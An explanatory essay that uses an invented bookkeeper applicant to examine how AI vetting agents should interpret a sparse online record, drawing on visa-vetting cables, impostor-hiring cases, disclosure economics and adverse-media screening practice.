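# How research agents should judge people whose online record is sparse or absent

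## How an agent vets a person, and why a record can be thin

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and trustworthiness before hiring them, lending to them, admitting them to a country or selling them something dangerous. Vetting agents, which are language models that search for information about a named person and report on them, now do a growing part of this work. They find pages of material about some people, but many others have a thin record, meaning there is little or no information about them in the sources the agent can reach. People disagree about what an agent may conclude from a thin record.

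Take an invented applicant, Daniela Moreira, who wants a job as a bookkeeper at a shipping company. Her CV lists eleven years of work at three firms. The company's agent finds one item, her name and the title "accounts assistant" on the staff page of a furniture wholesaler. It finds no professional profile, news story, court case or social media account. It could now write any of these reports:

- Possible concealment. The applicant claims eleven years of experience but has almost no online presence.
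- No concerns found. Searches of news, court and social media sources returned nothing negative.
- Not enough to judge. One source fits the applicant's stated employment. Nothing confirms or contradicts the rest of her CV.

All three reports rest on the same staff page. A recruiter who reads "possible concealment" will probably drop Moreira, since other candidates come without a warning. That report makes an adverse inference, a conclusion against a person drawn because information is missing. "No concerns found" is true, but it would be equally true of a fraudster the agent had failed to find, and a busy recruiter will take it as clearance. "Not enough to judge" is a verdict of undetermined, and it leads the recruiter to ring Moreira's former employers, which takes time.

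### Who runs these checks

Hiring is the most visible use. Employers who once ran a cursory web search now use AI to search more deeply and quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Knows What You Did Online. Now Your Employer Does, Too* (2026). Michelle (2026) also describes more employers analysing applicants' public activity before making an offer, in *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence*.

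Vetting a person has become very cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can assemble a profile from little more than a name and an affiliation, within ten minutes and for under $3. Over 90% of the facts it reported were correct, but they tested it on 30 researchers chosen for their rich public data. An employer therefore can't assume the same accuracy for someone like Moreira, though profiling her would cost about as little.

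Employers also run background checks on junior recruits more often than they used to. In Beijing News's *"暗箱"里的背调与不敢起诉的打工人* (2026), a senior HR manager recalls that internet firms hardly ever checked junior recruits between 2016 and 2018, but says the large ones now check nearly everyone. He attributes the change to a labour market that favours employers.

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to know their customers, so banks search for adverse media, meaning news or other public reports that link a person to crime or misconduct. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an open-source agent to do this search. Investors run similar checks on companies, and *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system for doing so. US consular officers review visa applicants'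 online presence under State Department cables. Anyone about to meet a stranger from a dating app can ask a chatbot with web search to look them up.

Vetting also applies to dual-use goods, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. For synthetic DNA, the standards compared in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* call for identity checks on every customer and legitimacy checks on those ordering sequences that could help build a dangerous pathogen. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested language models on part of that work in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

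### From a name to a verdict

The details differ between systems, but an agent has to identify the person, search, decide which results are about them, extract claims and give a verdict. Information can go missing at every step.

An agent first has to establish who the person is, because every later step depends on it. It may have a date of birth, an employer and an email address, or only a name. Other people share the name Daniela Moreira, so without a detail that sets her apart, the agent cannot safely treat anything it finds as hers. A work email address helps because its domain ties a person to an institution, but not everyone uses one. Researchers in China more often write from personal addresses, and *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) links this to more errors when models checked customers' email domains.

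The applicant may also be an impersonator. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how a single advertisement for a remote job drew AI-written applications and an impersonator. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by the recruiting-software company Greenhouse. The survey found that they struggle to tell real applicants from fake ones, and that more than half of the employers have added an extra human interview. A web search gives little protection, because an impersonator using the name of a well-documented engineer will appear to have a much better record than Moreira, who is who she claims to be but has only a staff page.

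The agent that Chernakov and colleagues tested then searches for the person's name and reads the top ten results. Its designers let users filter out social media profiles and directory sites as irrelevant, which is reasonable for a government minister, but a bookkeeper may appear only on those sites. The agent covers only English-language sources and leaves out any page that its software fails to parse, so the final score is the same as if an unreadable article did not exist.

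Some agents stop searching too soon. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a comparison of four AI services that find people for recruiters and sales teams, includes a request for researchers who had published on a particular topic at one conference. A general-purpose agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, returned 3 correct names but missed 12 that its rivals found. A reader could not tell from the agent's list alone that it was incomplete.

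Official registers often restrict access. The venture-capital system reads filings from the Greek business registry and turns to commercial databases when the registry data is unavailable. Its designers make it report missing information explicitly where it might otherwise invent an answer. That seems right, though it is easier to do for companies, because they have to file accounts and a missing filing is noticeable. Nobody has to publish a record of a bookkeeper's career, so an agent has no standard set of documents to check hers against.

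After collecting pages, the agent must decide which ones concern the right person. It can make a namesake error, attributing to one person the record of another with the same or a similar name, or it can discard a true record because the link looks too weak. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can make both mistakes. They ask the model how confident it is "that this document describes a person named" Daniela Moreira, for example. If the model takes that wording literally, it should be fully confident about an article on any Daniela Moreira. People with thin records are especially exposed to namesake errors because few pages about them exist to appear alongside the namesake's. If another Daniela Moreira went to prison for fraud, the ten results may all be about her.

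The agent then extracts claims from whatever is left. The wholesaler's staff page supports only the claim that somebody of that name worked there when the firm last updated the page. It gives no dates, so it cannot confirm eleven years of work. Sometimes a supplier has removed the detail before the agent or the recruiter sees it. Beijing News found that Chinese data vendors sell court results to background-checking firms as low, medium or high risk, with no account of the case. One software worker lost an offer from a large internet company because of a "yellow light" that stood for a lawsuit about a traffic accident. He had paid the damages within three days of the judgment taking effect.

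An agent's verdict depends heavily on the output format its designers chose. Chernakov and colleagues' agent ends with a risk score between 0 and 1 and a written justification. The score has no value for "undetermined". In their tests, people under US sanctions averaged between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model, and people with clean names averaged below 0.03. But the clean names belonged to prolific computer scientists, who have a great deal of harmless material online, and the tests included no group of people with thin records. A single bland staff page contains nothing negative, so Moreira would probably score near zero, as the computer scientists did.

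*PeopleSearchBench* would treat Moreira the opposite way. Its verifier checks each person against the searcher's criteria, such as a job title or a city, and gives a criterion without supporting evidence a zero, which here means unsuitable. *PeopleSearchBench* acknowledges that it may underrate people with a limited online presence. The same lack of information therefore makes Moreira look safe to a bank and unqualified to a recruiter, and neither result reflects anything she did. Acelas and colleagues' screeners could choose "undetermined", but their "flag" covered both a concern and information not found.

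### Four reasons for finding nothing

The simplest explanation for a thin record is that the person's career included nothing a newspaper or court would record, which is true of many careers. Moreira, for example, never sued anyone, committed a crime, won a prize or gave an interview.

A record can also be thin because nobody recorded what happened online. A former employer may have quietly dismissed the person over missing cash, or she may just as well have spent a decade catching other people's errors. An agent that looks only for trouble will tend to overlook the possibility of unrecorded good conduct.

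A record may also exist where the agent cannot reach it, because it is private, deleted, behind a paywall or in a language the agent does not search. Chen Xiao (2026), in *维权记录为何成了入职“拦路虎”*, describes two such records that surfaced in Chinese hiring checks. These checks use commercial databases and telephone calls, so they are a related setting and not a test of vetting agents. One job-seeker had sued after losing 70,000 yuan to a fraudster. The court published the ruling with his given name masked, and the public site returns it only to someone who has the case number. Background-checking firms found it anyway, and three employers turned him down. Another applicant searched the court site and telephoned the court but found no case in her name. A checking firm had found one, apparently a group action by the residents of her housing estate that she had signed years earlier and almost forgotten.

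China has no single public register of labour arbitration cases. People's Daily's *滥用背景调查，制造求职“隐形门槛”* (2026) describes a man who lost a job offer over a 2021 arbitration case that he could not find on any website. An agent limited to the open web would have called his record thin on the same day that a data vendor sold a report on him. Whether a record is thin therefore depends on which sources are searched. A lawful agent should not expect to match the vendors' access. An internet-law scholar whom Chen Xiao interviewed attributes most of that access to resold data, unauthorised entry into internal systems and illegally scraped databases.

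Deletion is the one cause of a thin record that can involve real concealment. Chen Xiao found sellers who offer to get litigation records taken down, and others who will pose as a former employer on the phone. A person with something to hide can therefore buy a thinner record, but so can the fraud victim who is tired of losing job offers, and the agent sees the same empty page in both cases. Deletion also doesn't always work. Chen and colleagues describe AI search products that kept showing personal details, including phone numbers, after users had deleted the original posts.

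The last possible cause is that the record is online but the agent missed it, or found it and could not tell whose it was. This is the only one of the four causes that better searching can fix without new access. An agent that finds nothing usually cannot tell which cause applies.

### The terms of the argument

A base rate is the share of people in a relevant group who have a given trait. If 2 in 100 applicants for bookkeeping jobs have a fraud conviction, an agent that knows nothing else about Moreira should start by assuming a 2% chance that Moreira has one. The estimate depends on the choice of group, which is often debatable.

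The likelihood ratio expresses how much a finding should move the agent from that starting point. It is how much more probable the finding, or the lack of one, is if the person has the trait than if they do not. Suppose that 60 in 100 honest bookkeepers leave as little trace online as Moreira, and 66 in 100 dishonest ones. The ratio is 1.1, and her thin record hardly matters. Had the figures been 5 and 50, the ratio would be 10 and the thin record would count heavily against her. (All these numbers are invented.)

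Search sensitivity is the probability that a search would return a record of something if it were true. It varies with the search and the kind of fact. An agent that is very good at finding newspaper articles may still have a sensitivity near zero for criminal convictions if the courts in the relevant country do not publish them by name.

An agent's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the things it predicts turn out to be true. If an agent gives each of a hundred applicants a 20% chance of having misstated their employment, about twenty of them should have done so. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability in this sense, and Chernakov and colleagues describe calibrating their own risk scores as an open challenge.

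Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, whether or not it matches the real uncertainty. If an agent puts "may" and "possibly" into every report, a recruiter can't tell which reports to doubt. Even a hedged phrase like "possible concealment" could lose Moreira the job. An agent can also abstain, which means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient.

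## The view that a missing record is a warning sign

A recruiter who reads "possible concealment" beside Daniela Moreira's name might be right to take it seriously. Moreira knows what she did over the past eleven years, and the company does not. She gains by making a good record easy to find or by hiding a bad one. People with something to hide should therefore be more common among applicants with thin records than among applicants in general. Wrongly trusting an applicant can also do the company more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If it rejects an honest bookkeeper, it can hire the next candidate, but an embezzler may empty an account before anyone notices.

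Officials and security firms already treat a missing online record as a warning sign in visa applicants and remote workers. They wrote most of their guidance for human officers and recruiters, but a company could easily copy it into a vetting agent's instructions.

### Visa applicants with private or missing accounts

On 30 May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sent every US embassy and consulate a cable about vetting visa applicants travelling to Harvard University, including students, guest speakers and tourists. In the cable, the State Department's *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025), he told consular officers to consider whether "the lack of any online presence" or a private social media account might reflect evasiveness and cast doubt on an applicant's credibility. He likened both to failing to provide information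 on request. Reuters' *Trump administration orders extra vetting of all visa applicants linked to Harvard* (2025) described the cable as a significant expansion of President Trump's crackdown on the university.

Officers had to refuse even an otherwise eligible applicant, pending a review. They then asked the applicant to make all social media accounts public, warned that restricted accounts could look like an attempt to hide something, and passed the case to a fraud prevention unit. According to Bloomberg's *Rubio Says Lack of Social-Media Profile Could Prompt Visa Denial* (2025), having no online presence might be enough evidence for a denial. The cable allows that outcome, because officers must refuse anyone they do not find credible. But Rubio told them to consider the absence and did not make it an automatic ground for refusal.

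The Harvard order was a pilot. On 18 June a second cable, 25 STATE 59756, extended online vetting to all applicants for student and exchange-visitor visas. The public text of this cable, the State Department's *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025), was transcribed from a copy that circulated among immigration lawyers, and the transcriber called the cable "purported". Its exact wording is therefore less certain than that of the Harvard cable, which Reuters saw.

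In the second cable, the department separated two situations that Rubio's first cable had put into one sentence. Paragraph 8 repeats the request to make accounts public and the warning about hiding. Under paragraph 15, an officer who cannot see part of an applicant's online presence because an account is private must treat this like any other failure to supply requested information and consider whether it "reflects evasiveness". Only paragraph 13 covers applicants who seem to have no online presence at all. There, the department suggests that locally employed staff can provide context when officers assess credibility. For example, a colleague who grew up in the country might know that students from a certain region rarely use the platforms the officer has searched.

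The department gave this job to human officers, who have resources that an agent reading search results would lack. The officer who interviews an applicant also does the online vetting and weighs the results alongside the interview and the documents. The cable bars managers from setting processing quotas, so that officers can take the time they need. If a developer copied paragraph 15 into an agent's instructions and left out the interview and the local colleague, the agent would treat a missing record as suspicious but have no way to check whether the suspicion was justified.

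The department justified the Harvard order by citing violence and antisemitism on campus and the need to identify applicants with a history of either. In June it argued more broadly that officers should find problems before they issue a visa, because removing a foreign national from the United States is slow, expensive and difficult even after a clear violation. It also cited FBI warnings that foreign powers use American universities to steal technology, and an internal study suggesting that almost half of international students try to stay in the country, legally or illegally.

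These are reasons for careful vetting, but they don't show that people with private or missing accounts are more dangerous than others. The examples in the June cable all involve something an officer found: an arrest in the local news, an endorsement of Hamas, evidence of illegal work on an earlier visit. The department gives no example of a closed account that turned out to hide anything.

US visa law also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show credibly that they will do only what the visa allows. An officer can therefore refuse an applicant for lack of proof without concluding that the applicant is hiding something. A vetting agent could make the same distinction by writing "the applicant has not documented this" instead of "possible concealment". Most employers have no such legal rule, but they can set their own standard of proof for a job.

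The policy has since spread beyond students. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added foreign journalists, certain Canadian and Mexican professionals and those professionals' dependants. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on 1 October. The review already covered H-1B workers, fiancés, religious workers and the visa classes for witnesses, informants and victims. The department tells the newly added applicants to make their profiles public, but its announcement has no rule for people without profiles.

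### Impostors with new or borrowed histories

The view has better factual support in remote hiring, where some applicants use invented identities. North Korea places skilled IT workers in foreign companies this way and uses their income to fund its weapons programmes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the proceeds at an estimated $800 million a year. The Hacker News (2026) reported a warning from Norway's security service that Norwegian businesses have hired such workers too.

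An invented person has no past, and a convincing one is hard to fake. Someone can write a false CV in an afternoon, but it is much harder to create ten years of small traces left by other people, such as a colleague's old post or a name in a conference programme, especially for many identities at once. ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* describes a group that had created at least 22 personas and was applying for as many as 60 jobs a day. Identities produced in such numbers will often look new.

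Investigators do find sparse online records in cases of suspected employment fraud. The identity-management company Okta followed an operative it calls JJ, who created and abandoned several personas over two years and until recently told recruiters that he had no LinkedIn profile. When a suspected operative does have a profile, Okta's analysts treat having few connections, posts and recommendations as a sign that it is not authentic. Nisos, an investigations firm that was itself a target, lists limited online presence among its indicators of employment fraud, along with new email addresses and "no breach history". An email address that someone has used for years has probably appeared in at least one data leak, so an address in no known leak may be only a few weeks old.

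In May 2022, US agencies published a list of warning signs that included "surprisingly simple" portfolio websites, social media profiles and developer profiles. Compliance Cohort's *Advisory on North Korea IT Workers* reproduces the list. A US Treasury fact sheet from the same year advised checking whether an applicant's name, location, education and work history agree across all their profiles. An agent can make that comparison only if the person has several profiles.

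Official advice now puts more weight on contradictions. The FBI (2025) told employers to compare photographs and contact details with social media profiles, confirm past jobs and degrees directly with employers and universities, and meet applicants in person where possible. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The signs it lists for employers include a face that does not match the photo ID, refusal to join a video call, unusually low rates and requests for payment in cryptocurrency. It does not list a thin or missing online record. The governments tell employers to look for several signs together, and even then describe only a "possibility" of fraud.

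The impostors have changed their methods too. "Recruitment Red Flags" (*Security Management*, 2025), an account of an FBI briefing that year, describes North Korean applicants with well-polished LinkedIn profiles. ITPro has also reported that operatives steal real people's profiles to apply for jobs. An agent therefore can't treat a full record as proof of identity. The Security Alliance, a group quoted by The Hacker News, recommends asking candidates to send a connection request from the LinkedIn account they listed. This tests whether the candidate controls the account, however long or short its history.

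Screening firms have also moved towards checking the person directly. Burt (2026) reports in *Checkr layers biometrics, data analysis and fraud signals to catch fake candidates* that the background-check company Checkr launched tools in October that combine biometrics, deepfake detection and signals from devices and data.

A thin record is some evidence of an invented identity, especially for a remote programming job where most real applicants have public code or a professional profile. But a list of traits drawn from known impostors doesn't show how many genuine applicants share them, so an agent can't use it to tell how much more common a thin record is among impostors than among genuine applicants. The evidence may be much weaker for a bookkeeper than for a programmer.

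### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists have a more general argument for suspicion that does not depend on any particular kind of fraud. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know the quality of their goods. These sellers may keep quiet or be vague, but they cannot lie, because the buyer can check any statement. Both concluded that buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out.

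Suppose four freelance programmers produce work worth $10, $20, $30 and $40 an hour. Each has a certificate that states this value exactly. A client can check the certificates for free, nobody can forge them, and the client knows that all four programmers have one. The client pays each programmer what it thinks their work is worth.

| What the client pays a silent programmer | Who earns more by showing the certificate | Who is still silent |
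|---|---|---|
| $25, the average of all four | $30 and $40 | $10 and $20 |
| $15, the average of the two left | $20 | $10 |
| $10 | Nobody | $10 |

If all four keep quiet, the client can't tell them apart and offers each the average, $25. The two best programmers can do better than that, so they show their certificates. The client now knows that a silent programmer is worth either $10 or $20, and cuts the offer to $15. The $20 programmer then has a reason to show a certificate too. Only the $10 programmer is left, and the client can work out their value without seeing a certificate. Economists call this process unravelling.

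The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box "at least six apples". If it held seven, the seller would have written seven, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. A recruiter can likewise suspect that "more than five years' experience" on a CV means barely more than five.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", but he also describes a case where less skepticism is warranted. If the buyer has time for only a few facts, the seller presents the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. A job missing from a one-page CV may just have been less impressive than the jobs included.

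Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, to compare their beliefs with their choices. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the early steps, but unravelling was incomplete. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

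In the example of the four programmers, such trust would cost the client money. If the client keeps offering $22 an hour to programmers who say nothing, the $10 and $20 programmers both have good reason to stay silent. Their work is worth an average of $15 an hour, $7 less than the client pays.

This result is probably the best support for the view. People tend to judge silence too favorably, and those with bad news take advantage of it. A recruiter is unlikely to get the feedback that might correct this habit, because a company seldom learns how the people it didn't hire turned out. An agent could therefore help by pointing out unanswered questions. But every sender in the game had information to disclose, and the receivers knew it, so the experiment cannot show how to interpret silence from someone who may have nothing to disclose.

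### When there may be nothing to disclose

Milgrom acknowledged this limit. In his model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that a more realistic model could leave the buyer unsure how much information the seller has, but he did not pursue the idea.

Suppose the example now has 80 programmers, 20 at each of the four values, and half of each group never took the test. The client can't tell a programmer who has no certificate from one who is hiding a bad certificate. Those with certificates for $30 and $40 still show them. The silent group contains 40 people with no certificate, worth $25 on average, plus ten hiding certificates for $10 and ten hiding certificates for $20. The average value of these 60 people is about $21.67.

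At that price the $20 programmers do better by keeping quiet, so the unravelling stops. Silence is still slightly bad news, because the client's estimate falls from $25 to $21.67. But a client who assumed the worst would offer $10 to everyone in the silent group and underpay 40 of the 60. The fewer people who have a certificate, the less silence reveals. (A later section works out how much an absence should count in general.)

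A private account is fairly close to the original game. The officer knows it exists, the applicant can make it public in a minute, and the officer can then read it. If the applicant refuses after a clear request, the officer has learned something, though perhaps not much. The visa form collects social media identifiers, so an applicant who leaves that part empty is in effect claiming to have no accounts. An officer could disprove the claim by finding an account, but an applicant who never had one cannot prove it. The June cable reflects this difference better than the Harvard cable does.

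Even a private account is a poor warning sign if making it public could harm its owner. Applicants must open their accounts to everyone, not only to the consular officer. The Identity Project, a civil liberties group, argues in *US State Dept. says silence or anonymity on social media is suspicious* (2025) that anonymity can be a matter of life and death for dissidents, victims of discrimination and people living under repressive governments. It gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where it says blasphemy and disparaging the royal family are capital crimes. It warns that US agencies might share what they collect with an allied government, and that posts can be held against a person's friends and contacts.

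The group concludes that officials cannot lawfully treat silence or anonymity as suspicious, and it wants the Harvard directive withdrawn. Whether or not it is right about the law, its objection is strong, because dissidents and dangerous applicants may both keep their accounts private, and a private account does little to tell them apart. The expanded policy now covers witnesses, informants and victims, some of whom have obvious reasons to stay hard to find. The department could fairly reply that its officers need only consider evasiveness and can accept a good explanation. But an applicant may be afraid to explain, especially to local staff.

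Applicants also have to guess what an officer will dislike. Everyone in Grossman's example agrees that more apples are better, so a seller with a full box has no reason to hide the number. Consular officers look for hostility towards American culture, government or founding principles, and under the June cable they must also weigh a history of political activism. A student with a few photographs from a peaceful protest can't be sure how an officer will read them, and might keep the account private even though nothing in it should disqualify the student.

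If recruiters and officers start treating a thin record as a warning sign, people who plan to deceive them will build fuller ones. North Korean operatives already do this, and Chinese job-seekers can pay someone to pose as a former employer. An honest bookkeeper who has never thought about her online presence won't build up her record. The sign would then become less reliable the more people used it, and a larger share of those it flagged would be honest.

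Nobody has asked Moreira to disclose anything, so she has not refused. The agent searched for her without her knowledge, so neither the visa rule on private accounts nor the theory of unravelling applies to her yet. The shipping company could change that by asking for a payslip or a manager's name from each of her three employers. Most people who have worked somewhere for several years can easily supply one or the other. If she refused without giving a reason, the company would have fair grounds for suspicion. If she answered that one of the firms had closed and its manager had died, the company could check both claims.

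## The view that an empty search clears the person

Banks and employers mostly start from the opposite assumption to the visa cables. They search for something bad about a person and go ahead if they find nothing. By that standard, the shipping company's agent should write "no concerns found" beside Daniela Moreira's name, and the company can hire her.

Xapien, which sells AI research reports on people and organisations, presents this view to its customers. Dowling's *High profile vs Low profile subjects*, a page on the firm's help site, says that a report on someone with little or no online footprint may look sparse, but "it shows there's nothing significant to flag". On this view, customers can take confidence from an almost empty report as well as from a full one.

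### How the checks work

In adverse-media screening, a bank looks for a customer's name in a commercial database of crime stories, or searches the web for the name with words such as "bribe" or "money laundering". A possible match raises an alert, and an analyst or an automatic rule then decides whether the story is about this customer and whether it matters. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering, as Crosman reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026). Such an agent has nothing to research when a customer raises no alert.

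Criminal-record checks work the same way. A checking company collects court data, looks for entries that match the applicant's name and date of birth, and passes them to the employer. If it finds none, the hire goes ahead.

The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that UK industry guidance recommends adverse-media searches as an extra measure but doesn't prescribe how banks should carry them out. A result of "nothing found" can therefore follow a week of searching in four languages or a single query in English.

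### The case for letting the person through

Most people have done nothing that would disqualify them. If 2 in 100 applicants for bookkeeping jobs have a fraud conviction, as in the earlier invented example, an agent that cleared every applicant would be right about 98 of them. If it instead treated every sparse record as suspicious, most of the people it suspected would be honest.

An investigation also has to end somewhere, because there is always another newspaper to search. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, accepts this in its 2022 *Negative News Screening FAQs*. The press pays little attention to ordinary retail customers, good or bad, so a bank may run a narrower search on them, or none if it would add almost nothing. The group suggests that anti-fraud databases might work better. If a bank may open an account for an ordinary customer without searching the news, it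 would be odd to reject one because a search found nothing.

It also seems fair to put the burden of proof on the accuser. Moreira cannot prove that she never stole from an employer, but someone who accuses her of it can produce a judgment, a police report or a witness. This rule protects people with thin records better than any other, since the lack of a record doesn't count against them.

These are good reasons to let Moreira through, but they would hold equally well if the agent had never searched. A bank that skips the search accepts a small risk and learns nothing about the customer. Xapien's help page goes further by treating the empty report as information about the person. Whether that is right depends on search sensitivity, which the three arguments leave out.

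The burden of proof also applies only to an accusation of theft, not to Moreira's own claim of eleven years' experience, which a search for crime stories cannot confirm. "No concerns found" may be a reasonable answer to the question of theft, but it leaves the CV unchecked.

The European Supervisory Authorities told banks in *The Risk Factors Guidelines* (2018) that the absence of a criminal conviction may not be enough to dismiss an allegation. Banks should judge the allegation by the quality and independence of its source and by how persistently others report it. The European Banking Authority has since replaced these guidelines, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Revised Guidelines on Risk Factors for Money Laundering* (2021). A new EU authority took over the work at the end of 2025 and was consulting on its own due-diligence standards in February 2026, as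 HSF Kramer (2026) reports.

### No adverse report and no adverse conduct

In another invented example, 100 bookkeepers have stolen from their employers. The employers catch 50 of them, dismiss 30 quietly and take 20 to court. Newspapers or court websites name 10 of the 20, and an agent finds 8 of those 10. The agent has done well to find 80% of the published reports, but it has missed 92 of the 100 thieves. A firm could truthfully advertise the 80% figure, and a recruiter could easily mistake it for the chance that the agent will catch a thief.

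Banks can make a similar mistake when they check, as they must, whether a customer is a "politically exposed person", meaning someone who holds or has held a prominent public office. Many buy databases of such people. In *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013), the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warns that a bank may wrongly assume a customer isn't politically exposed because the name isn't in the database. The databases go out of date, may leave out whole categories of official and draw mostly on public information. Government lists have the same problem, and a person missing from one may still hold office.

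Public office is one of the most visible facts about a person, whereas embezzlers try to hide what they do. If a bank can't rely on an empty search to show that someone isn't a politician, it has even less reason to rely on one to show that someone isn't an embezzler.

Chernakov and colleagues tested a vetting agent on people from regulatory watchlists, which record fines, bans and warnings to investors. Their average risk score was about 0.17 with each of the three models, far closer to the computer scientists' near-zero scores than to those of people under US sanctions. The researchers regard this as a suitable middle level of risk. Some of the offences may well have been minor, and a low average can include a few high scores. Still, a bank that treated a low score as clearance would probably have cleared many people whom a regulator had already acted against.

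The agent's design may contribute to this, because it scores each document separately and then averages the scores for each question. One report of a fine can therefore count for little beside nine bland pages about the same person.

Criminal-record checks can also miss charges, even when courts and police have recorded them. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* describes research by the criminologists Robert Stewart and Sarah Lageson on 101 people in New Jersey. They compared each person's official state record, which police tie to fingerprints, with one report from a regulated background-check company and one from an unregulated provider. About 90% of the participants had at least one charge missing from their reports, and more than half had at least one charge listed that wasn't theirs.

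This shows that commercial checks are often incomplete for people who have a record. It doesn't mean that nine in ten of these people would have appeared to have no record, since an employer whose report omits one of five charges still learns of the other four. Stewart attributes the errors largely to matching people by name, alias and birth date instead of fingerprints, and a vetting agent on the open web has to match people in much the same way.

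### What a search can miss

A search can come up empty because of language or spelling. The Wolfsberg Group says that in many markets the minimum standard is to compare names in Latin letters, and a single name can have several Latin spellings. Its example is Piotr Czajkowski, also spelled Pyotr Tchaikovsky and Piotr Chaykovskiy. An agent that searches for only one spelling may miss a story that uses another. FATF suggests searching media in the customer's country of origin, which helps only if the agent can read the language.

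The local press may also be unable to report the story. The Wolfsberg Group recommends checking the Press Freedom Index before believing a bad report, because a government can use newspapers to accuse its opponents of invented crimes. An agent should also check the index when a search finds nothing. Where the ruling party controls the papers, they may never mention a minister's business partner who takes bribes, so an empty search is very weak evidence that he is honest.

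In many countries the names of people facing prosecution are not public, and data-protection law may let people have unfavourable material removed. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that a search engine is of limited value in such cases. An agent also cannot read a judgment that is sealed or exists only on paper.

People change their names. If Moreira married four years ago and took her husband's surname, an agent that searches only for "Daniela Moreira" will find nothing from the first seven years of her career. Searching for every name she has used would help, but it would also turn up more namesakes. One man in Stewart and Lageson's study had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a far longer record, and background checks attributed the other man's charges to him, including attempted murder. The error persisted for decades and helps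 explain why he struggled to find a decent job.

Some gaps are deliberate. To keep the number of alerts manageable, a bank can limit how many years back it searches, look only for convictions and ignore investigations, or leave out offences unrelated to financial crime. It can also close an alert automatically when the birth date in the article differs from the customer's by a year, and discount blogs and tabloids as unreliable. Each rule makes some sense for a bank. But a nursery vetting its staff with the same product might see "nothing found" for someone convicted of assault, because the product doesn't search for assaults.

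Xapien also filters its results. According to its help page, a report may look sparse because the sources were poor or uncorroborated, such as "a single name mention". This is a sensible guard against namesake errors, but it means a sparse report can omit something the software found. That is hard to reconcile with Xapien's promise on the same page that "no significant details are overlooked". Elsewhere, Xapien says its platform can "read all of the content online" about a person. Even if it could, most of the bookkeepers in the example above would have nothing online to read.

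### Who pays for a mistake

The company loses money if it treats an empty search as clearance and Moreira turns out to be a thief, but she loses the job if it treats the search as a sign of guilt and she is honest. The company can protect itself in other ways, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or phoning her last manager, while Moreira can do very little about a report she has never seen. For an ordinary job, wrongly clearing someone seems the more tolerable mistake, because the company that makes it bears the loss and could have checked further.

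A mistaken clearance can harm people other than the one who relied on the search. A care home that hires a violent nurse puts its residents at risk, and a company that sells dangerous DNA to the wrong customer puts everyone at risk. The seller may not have enough reason of its own to look harder. (A later section covers a look-alike institution that passed AI checks.) A thin record isn't a sign of guilt, but the seller should require positive evidence of who the customer is and why they want the goods, and a search that finds nothing bad doesn't provide that evidence.

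Although banks have strict duties to identify their customers, European supervisors' 2018 guidelines had them ask whether a customer has legitimate reasons for lacking robust proof of identity, "perhaps because they are an asylum seeker". The bank has to consider an innocent explanation first, but it still has to deal with the missing proof.

### What a negative finding should contain

The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to record the reasoning behind their decision on every alert, including false ones. An empty search raises no alert, so there is no decision to explain. The group also recommends systems that let a bank review past searches and their settings, which are the only record of an empty search. LexisNexis, which has a commercial interest because it sells a licensed news database, recommends keeping the exact query, the date range, the jurisdictions, the types of source and the results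 at that moment. The results need to be kept because the same query can return different pages next month, or to a different user today.

All of this describes the search. A recruiter also has to know what the sources could not have contained, since that determines how far to rely on them. A defensible negative finding should therefore state:

- the sources the agent searched, and any it tried but could not open;
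- every name and spelling it tried, and in which languages;
- the date of the search and the years it covered;
- what those sources would not contain even if it were true.

For Moreira, the agent might write:

> The agent found no adverse report. On 3 November 2026 it searched the open web, two national newspaper archives and the commercial court's website for "Daniela Moreira" and her earlier name, "Daniela Prates", in Portuguese and English, from 2015 onwards. Two pages would not open. Criminal courts in the region do not publish judgments by name, and newspapers rarely report dismissals. The search would probably not have found a conviction for theft, and it did not confirm her past employment.

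This is longer than "no concerns found" but still takes less than a minute to read. The last two sentences have to fit the person and the job, or recruiters will soon start skipping them.

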